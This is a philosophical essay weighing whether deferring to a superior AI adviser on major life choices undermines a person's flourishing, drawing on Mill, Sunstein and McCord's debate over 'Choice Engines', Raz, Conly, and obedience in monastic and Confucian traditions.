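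In a rival version of Mill's muscle metaphor, choosing is a muscle that gets tired, so people who have to make more choices are likelier to make bad ones. The economist Boudreaux (2013) objects to this view in *Muscling In*, after a newspaper caption attributed it to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Both versions could be true, since exercise tires a muscle over an hour and strengthens it over a year. If choosing tires people in the same way, someone who cares about developing her judgment has a reason to save it for choices that are worth the effort.

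It is less clear which choices develop the faculties. Choosing between brands of toothpaste probably does little for anyone's judgment. Exercising the legs does not strengthen the arms, and similarly, someone who makes excellent business decisions may still be unpractised at decisions about her family. Mill says human nature should develop "on all sides", like a tree, which suggests that a person should keep making some choices of each important kind herself.

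Mill also overstates his case when he says people use these faculties *only* in choosing. The woman can exercise judgment by testing her adviser's reasons, by helping a friend with a similar problem, or by thinking through what she would have done in her mother's place. Making the final choice adds something, because she has to live with it, but people also learn a good deal about judging from cases in which they decide nothing.

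The argument from growth has little force against a single act of deference by the woman. She is 41 and has made many decisions already, so one more or less will hardly change her ability to make them. A decision like this may come only once or twice in a lifetime, so it is poor practice for anything. Any special reason to make it herself must be that it shapes so much of her life, and that reason belongs to the argument from worth.

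### The dispute over Choice Engines

Sunstein and Brendan McCord disagreed in 2026 about whether AI weakens Mill's case for letting people choose. McCord chairs the Cosmos Institute, an organisation concerned with AI and human flourishing. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) treats Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defining figures of liberalism and emphasises the "epistemic foundations" of their case for freedom, meaning its basis in what choosers know. He defends "Choice Engines", AI systems that could help people overcome missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

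He had described these systems at length in *Brave New World?* (2024). A person tells a Choice Engine about herself and what she wants, and it returns a recommendation or a short list. She might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery. Choice Engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might offer only a menu, while another might add warnings and extra clicks before a user picks a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every option except the one it rated best.

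Sunstein argues in part that people differ, and that measures aimed at everyone often help the wrong ones. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to affect people who have no trouble with self-control more than people who do. A Choice Engine could direct help to those who need it. He is especially concerned with "present bias", the tendency to neglect one's own future. He cites research by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the purchase price, though he also reports studies that found buyers quite attentive to fuel economy. In an earlier essay for the New York Review of Books, he said that, contrary to Mill, outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the people choosing.

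Sunstein gives a good reply to Mill's argument from knowledge, but McCord complains in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that it answers nothing else in Mill. He quotes Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and accuses him of attending only to the words. McCord takes the music to be the passage that compares our faculties to muscles. Mill argues there that people get better at choosing by making choices, even if a particular choice is bad. A woman who accepts one recommendation for a car loses almost nothing. If she accepts recommendations on every important matter for ten years, she will still be free to refuse them but may no longer be able to judge when she should.

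McCord calls this a ratchet. The better the engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the more she defers, the further her own judgment falls behind. He adds that people who habitually defer to a helpful engine will be the least able to notice when one starts to exploit them. He also expects people brought up to deliberate to use the engines as tools, while others let the engines judge for them. He thinks Sunstein overlooks half of Hayek's argument. On McCord's reading, much of what people know about their circumstances does not exist until they act and bear the consequences, so no system can collect it beforehand. For example, the woman may not discover how much her work matters to her until she tries to write her resignation letter.

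In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein warns that Choice Engines may be too coarse, may have biases of their own, or may serve self-interested designers. He does not list the loss of the user's ability to judge, but one of his own examples shows why it might belong there. He asked ChatGPT which large dog he should get, received eight breeds, and called the answer excellent, explaining that he happens to know a lot about dogs. Someone who had always left such questions to the software could not have checked the answer.

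Still, Sunstein's writings suggest a better answer to McCord than the option to refuse. A Choice Engine can leave the evaluating to the user. Sunstein imagines a "Tell Me Everything" version as well as a "Keep It Simple" one, and engines that would show how the ranking of cars changes when the user counts the harm that emissions do to other people. A woman who uses an engine like that has more information to judge with than before. He could also argue that working out fuel costs is tedious and teaches little, and that because people have "limited mental bandwidth", a phrase from *forcing people to choose is paternalistic*, an engine that handles the cars may leave her more attention for her father. His general approach can also take growth into account. In *choosing not to choose*, he says the case for making people choose depends largely on the costs of deciding and of error, but he also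 considers the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences.

McCord is wrong that a framework like Sunstein's "cannot represent" the difference between a person who judges well and one whose engine judges well for her. If losing her ability to judge would harm her later, a long enough calculation of her welfare will include that harm. The calculation misses the difference only if the engine never fails and she never needs the ability again. In that case the argument from growth no longer applies, and an objector has to rely on the argument from worth, which McCord uses less than his talk of Mill's music would suggest.

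Before this dispute, McCord had argued in *Tool or Tyrant* for combining a broadly Aristotelian ethics with a defence of liberal freedom. He comes near Mill's argument when he distinguishes agency, being able to get what one wants, from autonomy, which he defines as authorship of the standards by which one judges the options. A Choice Engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. Somebody must decide what counts as a bias, and McCord thinks that in practice the engine will. In a process he calls "constitutional drift", the user gradually comes to accept the engine's account of what she "really" wants. She experiences this as becoming more rational, and she takes each choice she makes with the engine's help as evidence that it understands her.

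This is his best argument, and Sunstein's treatment of present bias supports it. Sunstein acknowledges that neglecting one's future is a mistake only if a person remains the same person over time and should care about her whole life. He accepts that judgment, as most people would, but recognises that it is philosophical. The woman's case is harder. Suppose she would rather spend the next two years near her father than be more satisfied in five years. An engine might classify this as present bias or as love. Data about her later satisfaction can't show which description is right, because the question is how much that satisfaction should count.

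The same worry applies to Sunstein's suggestion that AI might choose between the simple and the full version for the user, based on what it predicts she would pick if she were informed and unbiased. If it gives her the simple version, she may never see the considerations on which she would have disagreed with it. Defaults also work partly because people do not get round to changing them, so people can follow a default without paying attention, whereas Mill's average man followed a better judge "with his eyes open".

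McCord supports the ratchet more with argument than with evidence. He cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students practised with ChatGPT and then did worse in exams without it, and studies of software developers' speed and of how accurately people assess their own AI-assisted work. None of these concerns people's judgment about their own lives. The ratchet is a reasonable prediction that has not yet been observed, and it would be weaker among people who used Choice Engines for insurance but made their own decisions about career and family.

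Besides the argument from knowledge, Sunstein takes from Mill the idea of "experiments of living", which is central to his book *On Liberalism*, according to Stanford Law School's *Publius Symposium with Professor Cass Sunstein*. A libertarian review, *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, finds this idea in tension with his behavioural economics, in which the state tries to determine what is objectively good for citizens. Choice Engines raise a similar problem even without the state. A Choice Engine that relies on what similar people typically prefer has little information to use when someone wants to live in a way that hardly anyone has tried, which is the kind of experiment Mill most wanted to protect.

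In *Second-order agency*, a talk hosted by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Sunstein also argued that it is paternalistic to override people who want to leave certain decisions to others. Mill's liberalism would require him to agree, despite his ideal of character. If the woman knowingly leaves her own affairs to the adviser, Mill can tell her that she is making less of herself than she could, but by his own principle nobody may stop her.

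## The case for handing decisions to a better adviser

Other philosophers, including some who care about autonomy as much as Mill did, think the woman might be sensible to leave her affairs to the adviser. Most of their arguments concern what, if anything, she loses by choosing to hand the decision over, and don't require anyone to override her.

### Raz's conditions for following a directive

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority holds that an authority is legitimate only if it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. The theory is about directives that create duties, such as laws, whereas the adviser only makes recommendations, which the woman has no duty to follow. But his conditions for legitimacy suit advice too, and in *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) likens following an authority to following advice or using a technical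 device.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- The *normal justification thesis* says that a person should follow a directive if she would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by letting it guide her than by not doing so.
- The *independence condition* says that this holds only where conforming to those reasons matters more than deciding for oneself.
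- The *dependence thesis* says that the authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person.

According to Raz, a legitimate directive is more than another consideration to weigh, because it also gives the person a reason not to act on the considerations against it. A calculation shows why treating advice this way could make sense, even though it sounds servile. Suppose that the woman faces a hundred decisions, each with two options, one of them right. She would get 60 right and the adviser 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree about 44 times, and the adviser will be right in 32 of those cases. If she follows the adviser only when she already agrees with it, she still gets 60 right.

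Aristotle's and Mill's arguments leave her free to weigh a recommendation. But on these figures, each time she prefers her own view she is probably making a mistake, unless she can tell which disagreements are the exceptions. Sometimes she can; she may know, for instance, that her father always says he is fine when he isn't. Otherwise, a person who cares only about being right should adopt the recommendation without weighing it.

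Under the normal justification thesis, the adviser's skill at prediction justifies relying on its forecasts, but following its recommendation is justified only if it is also good at weighing her father's needs against her work. Suppose that it is.

The dependence thesis still rules out some advisers. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program its device to nudge users towards choices that serve the company, and such a device's advice would not be based on the woman's reasons. An honest adviser could also fail if it recommended whatever would leave her most satisfied in five years, because her father's illness is a reason for her to help him whether or not helping satisfies her.

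According to Kirby, the main purpose of the remaining condition, independence, is to recognise the value of autonomy. Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships, so they sometimes have reason to decide for themselves even if they will decide worse. His condition accurately describes the disagreement about the woman's choice but doesn't settle it. A defender of the constitutive claim will say that her choice is one of these cases, while someone who wants her to defer will say that getting it right matters more.

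Raz's theory therefore offers doubtful support to anyone who rejects the constitutive claim. He calls autonomy an aspect of the good life, and his theory allows for it. He adds that the importance of deciding for oneself may vary with the subject. Hardly anyone thinks it important to work out their own antibiotic dose, but few would let a better judge choose their spouse. An adviser that understood the independence condition would sometimes decline to recommend anything, because on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly.

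Raz also distinguishes conforming to a reason from complying with it. A person conforms if she does what the reason supports, and complies if she does it because she understands the reason and it motivates her. Authority helps people conform. If the woman moves on the adviser's word alone, she conforms to the reason her father's illness gives her but does not comply with it. This is close to Aristotle's distinction between doing just acts and acting justly. If he is right that acting well requires the agent's own grasp of the reasons, the woman has another reason to decide for herself, which bears on whether the independence condition is met.

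Kirby asks whether Raz needs a fourth condition for legitimate authority, that the person *reliably believes* the authority meets the other three. Some of Raz's work implies that he does, since he says that legitimate authorities must be knowable to their subjects. Other parts suggest that he doesn't, especially his view that a government may promote good ways of living. Kirby argues that Raz needs the condition in order to say that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgment.

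The extra condition is hard for the woman to meet. She can check the adviser's forecasts against what happened to other people, but no similar record shows whether it weighs fathers against careers correctly. She could compare its verdicts in other cases with her own, but then she would be trusting her own judgment of how to weigh such things, which the adviser was supposed to improve on.

### Deciding to defer

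*The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Raz's argument against that of Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz thought this claim rested on a misconception. He replied that autonomy does not mean deciding every issue on its merits, and that recognising when to follow someone else is one way of "wisely exercising one's autonomy".

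Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy in *The theory and practice of autonomy* (2008, first published 1988) supports this reply. He understands autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. On this account, whether the woman makes a given decision herself matters less than whether she endorses, on reflection, the way she comes to it. If she has thought about how she wants to live and would rather have a good adviser settle the large questions, she can follow its recommendation and still be autonomous.

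Accounts of this kind face a regress, which *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes as much discussed. If a desire is truly the woman's own because she has a higher-order desire to have it, something must also make the higher-order desire hers. McCord's "constitutional drift" gives this problem some practical importance, since years of following recommendations could lead the woman to endorse the arrangement.

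In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein argues against overriding people who would rather not choose, and his case does not depend on a theory of autonomy. He observes that many people know they lack information or have biases, and want an institution they trust to handle their health or retirement plans. Some would pay a good deal for this. He calls making them choose anyway "choice-requiring paternalism".

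In *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, Sunstein (2014) sees a strong case for a default rule, an option that takes effect unless the person picks another, in complex and unfamiliar areas. Choosing for oneself becomes more attractive where people understand the area well and their situations differ. Sunstein is advising policymakers, but the woman could use the same test. The result would be mixed, because she has never had to move a household for a sick parent but knows her father better than anybody.

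People also seem less eager to delegate than this argument might suggest. Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data on their past choices to choose for them. Most preferred to choose for themselves, according to an abstract posted by The Living Library. Distrust of sellers may explain this more than the value people place on choosing, so the result is weak evidence about how they would treat an adviser they have good reason to trust.

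Raz, Dworkin and Sunstein together make it hard to claim that deference is always a failure of autonomy. But if exercising judgment is itself part of a flourishing life, a person who decides once to defer has exercised it only once. She may also not be using the relevant skill, just as choosing an excellent architect shows good judgment about architects but doesn't involve designing a house.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people to political leaders. Just as a leader can hold office without any real power to decide, people can have authority over themselves and still fail to govern themselves. The woman can dismiss her adviser whenever she likes, but if she never looks closely enough to find a reason to, she is like a monarch who signs whatever her ministers put in front of her.

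Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that knowing what to hand over, to whom, and when to take it back is a large part of what people admire in a good manager or head of a household, so it seems arbitrary to count only first-hand deliberation. This reply works best if the woman still decides which ends matter. If she tells the adviser that her father comes first and her career second, and lets it work out the rest, she has done much of the deciding. But asking it what should come first hands over the part that practical judgment most obviously includes.

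### The financial adviser and the division of labour

Few people think worse of someone for using an accountant. Erler and Müller give the similar example of Theodore, who lets a financial adviser manage his retirement savings. They excuse him because life requires a great many decisions, and people need not value making all of them for its own sake. Theodore can rationally spend his time on pursuits he finds more rewarding and accept that he will never be much of an investor.

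This should appeal even to people who accept the constitutive claim, since exercising judgment is only one part of a good life. If the woman compares salaries, rents and home-care agencies every evening for two months, she has less time for her friends, her work and the father she is worrying about. Sunstein argues in *Autonomy by Default* that default rules can even increase people's autonomy by freeing them to concentrate on their most pressing concerns.

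The argument has a limit, because a person has to spend the freed attention on something. Friendship, work and thought are full of decisions, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth or which problem is worth a year's effort. If the woman delegates those as well, it is not clear what she has freed her attention for. So the division of labour justifies delegating decisions that merely supply what she needs for the things she cares about. Theodore's investment decisions are like this, since he wants an income from them. Choosing a home-care agency is probably like this too. Deciding whether to live near her father during his illness is not, because that decision is about what she cares about.

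Erler and Müller set a limit at weighty moral choices, but they consider one way around it. According to the "extended mind" thesis, which Andy Clark helped originate, an external device can become part of a person's mind. Among other conditions, the device must be reliably available, its information must be easy to access, and the person must more or less automatically endorse what it supplies. If Theodore always carried a moral adviser and always accepted its advice without hesitation, it could count as part of his mind, which would make its reasoning his own.

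Erler and Müller observe that this reply depends on a controversial thesis. It also has the odd consequence that Theodore has a stronger claim to have done the thinking himself when he thinks less about the advice, because automatic endorsement is one of the conditions. People who worry about deference worry about this behaviour, and a theory that reclassifies it as reasoning is unlikely to reassure them.

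Erler and Müller prefer a more modest reply. Many uses of AI advisers do not displace a person's reasoning, and even when a device recommends a specific answer, users can override it or follow it only after considering its justification. They think this could enrich someone's moral thinking. Their reply is a good defence of weighing recommendations, but not of adopting them without scrutiny. Erler and Müller do not say how much deference is too much in serious choices about a person's own life, which fall somewhere between Theodore's pension and a moral dilemma.

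### Conly on predictable error

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are much worse at running their lives than Mill supposed. She draws on psychological research showing that people overrate their own chances of good luck, give the present too much weight, and stick with whatever they already have. These errors don't cancel out over time because they tend in the same direction, and people keep making them even when they know about them. Conly thinks people mostly go wrong in choosing how to reach their goals. Smokers want long and healthy lives as much as anyone does, but smoking is a bad way to get them. Interference can therefore give people more of what they themselves want.

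Conly concludes that governments may sometimes forbid self-destructive choices, for example by banning cigarettes. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept her account of human error and use it to argue for voluntary delegation. The woman may be inclined to stay in her job simply because she already has it, and she may be too hopeful about finding another. An adviser without these tendencies could correct for them. AI advisers have biases too, but Erler and Müller point out that this is not automatically a reason to rely on people alone, since people's biases can be worse.

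The argument is strong when the woman's aim is clear and she is likely to pursue it badly, but weaker when she is unsure what to aim at. Nobody has shown that people make predictable errors in weighing a father's last years against a career, and it is hard to see how an experiment could show this, since the experimenters would first need to know the right answer.

Voluntary delegation also depends on the judgment that Conly distrusts. People who overrate themselves tend to think they don't need an adviser, which helps explain why Conly turns to coercion. But the woman does not have to be free of bias all the time. She could decide about the adviser on a calm day, with its record in front of her, and arrange things so that her bias on a worse day has less effect.

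### The "Claude Boys"

In late 2024 a joke spread on X about high-school students who carry an AI system everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. They "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", after the AI model made by the company Anthropic. Hundreds of people then adopted the identity online, with varying degrees of irony. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay from 2025, treats the joke as a warning, but first sets out four arguments for deference that a serious person might give:

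1. People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and they care too little about the future.
2. People are morally confused, because their intuitions evolved for life in small groups. A system that could find its way through the confusion better would make refusing to defer look negligent.
3. People cannot coordinate on problems such as climate change and pandemics. Hobbes thought that only a sovereign could bring conflicting wills into line, and software might do the same more efficiently.
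4. People fail to satisfy their own preferences. They drink too much and choose the wrong partners. If they report greater satisfaction when an algorithm guides them, then preferring autonomy is just another bias.

Only the argument from preferences concerns the good of the person who defers. The arguments from scale and moral confusion are that deference would do more good overall, and the woman might accept them and still think her own life would be worse if she deferred. The coordination argument relies on limiting people's choices, which goes beyond delegation. The argument from scale might not support her move, since an adviser that counted everyone equally could well tell her to stay where she is and give people in greater need the money that moving would have cost.

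The Cosmos Institute objects to that kind of advice, replying that people are not "optimization targets". It argues that a life is a pattern of loyalties and projects, and that an adviser that subordinates them to an impersonal total misunderstands what it is advising. This objection neither presupposes nor supports the constitutive claim, because it concerns what the adviser aims at. It would not apply to an adviser that started from the woman's loyalties.

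Two further objections also don't depend on the constitutive claim. The first is that if people have almost no idea what the best future looks like, they can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give a machine. The second is that if an adviser shapes people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them, their reported satisfaction is poor evidence that it has helped. This applies directly to the forecast of how satisfied the woman will be in five years. Both objections are reasons to doubt that the adviser is better, so neither applies if it is. The Cosmos Institute adds that a society in which too many people follow one decision rule would become fragile and stop experimenting. That would be a real loss to society rather than to her in particular.

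The reply that "life is not an outcome" presupposes the constitutive claim. The Cosmos Institute says the process of choosing, including struggle and error, is "constitutive of human development", so even perfect results leave people undeveloped if they did not work for them. The supporting remarks about trial and error, and about adolescents who learn from poor decisions, are versions of the growth claim, which gives little reason to object to a single act of deference by a 41-year-old woman.

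The reply that some goods resist measurement is only partly successful. If family love and a career have no common scale, the adviser may have no uniquely right answer to give, and the woman has more reason to settle the matter herself. This resembles Ober and Tasioulas's point about ranges of acceptable choices. But the Cosmos Institute also says that no gain in other dimensions can compensate for a loss of autonomy. This is the priority reading of the constitutive claim, and it does not follow from the lack of a common scale, because two goods can lack one without either outranking the other.

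The best argument for the constitutive claim is in the reply that "we live in particulars". Many choices matter because they express who a person is and how she relates to other people, and the Cosmos Institute argues that an external system cannot meet someone's commitments to family and friends for them without changing the nature of those commitments. For example, if a husband's secretary remembers his wife's birthday, chooses the flowers and signs the card, his wife still receives flowers, but she would be right to think that something was missing. The woman's father might feel the same if he learned that she had come because software recommended it, and that she would have stayed away just as readily.

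This argument derives the value of deciding from something most people already believe about love and friendship, rather than assuming that deciding is valuable in itself. It therefore covers less than the constitutive claim does, since people express little by choosing, for example, an insurance policy. Even within a family, it leaves room for some deference. A mother who takes her sick child to a specialist and does exactly what the specialist says shows her love by deferring, because the child needs the right treatment and she doesn't know what it is. The woman could defer in the same spirit about her father's medicines. It is harder to defer in that spirit about whether to be with him, because part of what he would value in her coming is that she had decided to.

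## Flourishing under obedience and in relational traditions

Some people promise to obey someone else for the rest of their lives because they think this is the best life open to them. Monks and nuns take vows of obedience, and Confucian writers have long taught sons to yield to their fathers. If people can flourish in this way without using their own practical judgment, it is hard to see how exercising it could be part of flourishing.

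### What a counterexample must show

A life counts against the constitutive claim only if the person flourishes, does not exercise practical judgment of their own, and is no worse off for the lack of it. The last condition is needed because something can be part of flourishing without being necessary for it. A person who flourished without exercising their own judgment, but would have been better off exercising it, would refute only the claim that exercising it is necessary for flourishing.

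Whether obedient monks flourish is hard to settle, because people disagree about religion. A believer may think that a monk who dies content at eighty has lived as well as anyone can, while an atheist may think he was kind and cheerful but mistaken about most of what mattered to him. It is also hard to tell whether he was worse off for not deciding things himself, since more independence would have changed the rest of his life too. It is easier to find out how much judgment he was supposed to give up, because the founders of religious orders wrote this down.

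### Benedict's monks

Benedict wrote his rule for monks in sixth-century Italy, and many monasteries still follow it. In a 1981 translation, *The Rule of Saint Benedict*, he asks monks to obey so promptly that they leave whatever they are doing unfinished. They may not do anything, "however small", without the abbot's order. If a monk carries out an order while grumbling in his heart, Benedict says, God will not accept the act.

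Translations of Benedict's chapter *Obedience* differ on what such monks give up. In one, they "no longer live by their own judgment", which would support a critic of the constitutive claim. In another, they give up their own "will" and follow "the judgment and command of another". The Latin word, *arbitrium*, can mean either judgment or will. A monk who gave up only his will could still form a view of what ought to be done, even though he could not act on it.

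Other chapters suggest that Benedict expects monks to have such views. Before any important decision, the abbot must call the whole community together, explain the matter and hear everyone's advice, because "the Lord often reveals what is better to the younger". The abbot then decides. A monk whose task is too much for him should accept it, choose a suitable moment, and patiently explain why he can't do it. If the abbot insists, the monk must recognise that this is best for him and obey, trusting in God's help.

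Near the end of the Rule, Benedict says that a monk should pursue what he judges better for someone else rather than for himself. So although a monk has handed over most decisions about his own life, he still needs a good deal of practical judgment about what is good for other people. When he sits with a dying brother, for example, he has to work out whether to talk, pray or keep quiet, and no abbot could tell him in advance.

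The monk has also made one very large decision, which is to promise obedience. Benedict requires a newcomer to knock at the door for four or five days before anyone lets him in. The newcomer then spends a year as a novice, hears the whole Rule read to him three times, and may leave at any point. Few people choose a career so carefully. Once he has made the promise, however, he may not leave, and even his own body is no longer his to control. If he takes the vow at twenty and lives to eighty, his flourishing over those sixty years can hardly consist in having made that one decision carefully.

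Some monks did not even choose to enter the monastery. Benedict lets parents offer a son who is too young to decide for himself, by wrapping his hand in the altar cloth together with the document that commits him. If such a boy grew up to flourish as a monk, and exercising judgment was part of his flourishing, he must have exercised it in the daily life of the monastery.

Benedict admires hermits who have lived in a monastery for a long time and are now "self-reliant" enough to fight their vices alone. He evidently thinks that years of obedience can prepare a person to manage without a superior. This also counts against Mill's view that people develop their judgment only by making choices.

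### Ignatius and obedience of the understanding

Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, asks for much more. In *Ignatius on Obedience*, a letter of 1553 to the Jesuits of Portugal, he says that merely carrying out an order scarcely deserves to be called obedience. A Jesuit should also want what his superior wants and, as far as he can, think what his superior thinks. Ignatius was writing during a crisis in which about thirty men left the order, so the letter is better evidence of his ideal than of how Jesuits behaved. But they took the ideal seriously enough to have the letter read aloud at meals once a month for generations.

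Ignatius argues, much as Conly does, that people should distrust their own prudence, because their understanding can go wrong just as their will can and they are usually biased judges of their own affairs. He also argues that nobody can go on obeying cheerfully while believing the orders are wrong. Aristotle would accept this second point, since he too thinks a good person's reason and desires agree. But Aristotle wants people to reach this agreement by reasoning well, whereas Ignatius wants them to adopt someone else's conclusion.

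Ignatius says that a superior with less prudence deserves just as much obedience, because the superior stands in the place of Christ, who will make up for his shortcomings. A Jesuit's reason for obeying is therefore quite different from that of the woman in the case, who follows her AI adviser because its advice is usually good.

Ignatius allows some exceptions. Nobody can make himself disbelieve what is plainly true, so obedience of the understanding applies only where the evidence is not compelling. This exception rarely covers the decisions for which people most need practical judgment, because the evidence in them is hardly ever compelling. It isn't compelling when the woman weighs her father's last years against her career. A Jesuit must also refuse an order that is plainly sinful. If he disagrees with an order, he may pray about it and then raise it with his superior, provided he is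 ready to be even more pleased with whatever the superior decides.

Ignatius recommends two techniques that leave little room for judgment. One is to look for reasons in favour of the superior's command rather than against it. This takes intelligence, as a barrister's arguing for a client does, but it is not deliberation, because the conclusion is already fixed. The other is to assume that the order is God's will and carry it out "without any inquiry". His example is Abba John, a monk who laboriously watered a dry stick for a year because he had been told to.

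A Jesuit who lived up to the letter would therefore come close to giving up his practical judgment, although he would still watch for sin and occasionally decide to speak. He may be worse off for it. Ignatius calls obedience of the understanding a noble offering because it gives up "so worthy a part of man", and such an offering is generous only if the thing offered is worth having. If so, the Jesuit has given up something good for something better, and he flourishes in spite of the loss.

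Ignatius also says that people who return their freedom to God perfect it rather than lose it, because they bring their wills into line with God's. If that is true, the perfect Jesuit may be a real counterexample. But the argument depends on the superior's orders expressing God's will, so it gives people who don't believe this no reason to think that the Jesuit's freedom is perfected. Even a believer could not extend the argument to AI advisers, because they do not hold Christ's place.

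### Aquinas on governing oneself while obeying

Nearly three centuries before Ignatius's letter, Thomas Aquinas argued that a person can obey and still govern himself. In *Question 104. Obedience* of the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's edition), he considers the objection that no one has to obey anyone else, because God left human beings "in the hand of" their own counsel. He replies that a person must act on his own counsel when he obeys his superiors, as in everything else.

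Aquinas argues that obedience takes more judgment than a single decision to obey. In *Of The Subjective Parts Of Prudence*, he says that lifeless things move only when something else moves them, but people under orders also move themselves, so they need their own prudence, his word for practical wisdom, to direct themselves in obeying. In *Whether prudence is in subjects, or only in their rulers?*, he compares a ruler's prudence to a master craftsman's skill and a subject's to a manual worker's. A mason who follows the architect's drawings still has to judge how each stone should sit. Unlike Aristotle, Aquinas holds that even a slave can have this kind of prudence, as a rational being rather than as a slave.

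He also counts willingness to learn from others as part of practical wisdom. In *Whether docility should be accounted a part of prudence?*, he observes that practical situations vary endlessly and no one can consider them all, so even learned people need others to teach them. Hesiod's second man would then be exercising part of practical wisdom when he listens to good advice.

Although Aquinas ranks obedience above the other moral virtues, he seems to accept a version of the constitutive claim. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, he discusses an objection very like Aristotle's comparison with medicine, that following the advice of prudent people is enough for living well. He answers that someone who does a good thing because another person's counsel moves him, and not in accord with his own reason, is not yet living well "absolutely speaking".

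He can hold both views if obedient people are using their own reason. The comparison with craftsmen explains how they could be, but it works only if the order leaves them something to figure out. "Look after the guests" leaves a great deal, but a monk who received only orders like "Water this stick," which leave almost nothing, would exercise his reason little by obeying them.

Aquinas also limits what a superior may command. According to *Question 104*, no human being can command the inner movements of another person's will, and neither masters nor parents can decide whether someone marries. Monks owe obedience only in matters that belong to their way of life. They may choose to obey in other matters too, but Aquinas calls it "indiscreet" to obey an unlawful order. A monk therefore has to judge which orders fall within these limits. Some large decisions are still subject to authority, since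 Aquinas says a son must obey his father in the conduct of his life.

If the judgment people use in carrying out orders counts, the woman gives up less by deferring than she seemed to. She might move only because the adviser recommended it, and then decide every day how to help her father without humiliating him. She would have given up her judgment on one important question but would still need it for many others.

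### Confucian deference and the duty to remonstrate

Confucian ethics gives a central place to filial piety (*xiao*), the love, respect and service that children owe their parents. In the early twentieth century, Chinese critics such as Chen Duxiu and Wu Yu argued that filial piety made people servile towards all authority. Defenders often reply that it includes a duty to remonstrate, or object, when a parent is about to do wrong.

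The defenders can cite good texts, such as the Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*. In it, a disciple asks Confucius whether simply obeying one's father counts as filial. "What words are these!" Confucius answers. He says that in ancient times a ruler with seven ministers who would object to his mistakes could keep his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that a father needs a son who will do the same.

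The philosopher Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, goes further. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*, he thinks people should follow what is right rather than their fathers. A filial son disobeys if obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to behave like an animal. But a son who disobeys when he could properly have obeyed is at fault. In a story Xunzi tells, Confucius adds that obedience is filial only if the son has examined why he is obeying. A son who lived like this would weigh his father's orders, much as the woman weighs a recommendation at the third degree of reliance, and would get plenty of practice in using his own judgment.

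In *How Remonstration Fails*, Sarkissian (2023) argues that defenders overstate the importance of such passages. Xunzi had relatively little influence on later Confucian thought, and other classical texts require far more submission. In one chapter of the *Ritual Record*, a minister should stand up to his ruler, but a son should conceal his father's faults and not oppose him. In another chapter, the son may object gently, but he must not resent it if his parents beat him until he bleeds. In *Elder Dai's Ritual Record*, Confucius's disciple Zengzi says that a son whose objections fail should do as his parents do "as if it is one's own idea". Most scholars think *Analects* 4.18 also requires the son to comply, although its grammar is ambiguous. Sarkissian adds that these duties do not depend on whether the parents are good.

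The son Zengzi describes still uses his own judgment when he sees that his father is wrong and says so, but he doesn't get to decide. He resembles the Athenian women who could deliberate but lacked authority. If he then manages to treat his father's plan as his own idea, he is doing something like what Ignatius asks of Jesuits, although Zengzi's reason is that quarrels cause disorder. Peace at home is valuable, but a son who has to pretend to himself to keep it seems worse off than one whose father listens.

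Families that get on well are a more interesting challenge to the constitutive claim. Suppose that the woman, her father and her brother talk for a month about who should live where, and arrive at a plan that none of them would have thought of alone. Nobody could say whose judgment it was, but there is no reason why "one's own" judgment has to be solitary. A cellist in a string quartet performs just as much as a solo pianist does. Each person exercises their own judgment by taking part in the reasoning, which the woman would not do if her father and brother settled everything and told her afterwards. Cross-cultural experiments on choice can show how people react when relatives choose for them, but not whether they have lost the good of exercising their own judgment.

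### Deferential wives and pious women

Feminist philosophers have long argued that people learn to govern themselves through relationships, and some think that standing in the right relationships is itself part of self-government. These views, known as "relational autonomy", raise an awkward question about women who willingly take a subordinate place.

The best-known character in this debate is the deferential wife in Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and willingly moves to another city so that he can have a better job. She is happy, but she tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Hill thinks she fails to appreciate that she is her husband's moral equal. His criticism is moral, so it leaves open whether she is worse off. The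 woman with the AI adviser might also move for someone she loves, but she would resemble the deferential wife only if she thought her own work and friends hardly counted.

On Dworkin's account of autonomy, a wife who reflected on her deference and endorsed it could be autonomous. Marina Oshana disagrees, arguing in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) that a person is autonomous only if she has real power over the important matters in her life. Oshana imagines a former doctor living under the Taliban who has sincerely embraced, for religious reasons, a life in which men control what she may do. Oshana says this woman does not govern herself, however carefully she has thought about the life she has embraced.

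This seems correct as a claim about power, but having more power over one's life doesn't mean using one's judgment more. Benedict's monk has little power over his life after his vow, but he may still use his judgment every day in looking after others. The woman has far more power than he does because she can still dismiss her adviser, yet she may use her judgment less. Someone could therefore accept all of Oshana's view and still deny that using one's judgment makes a life better.

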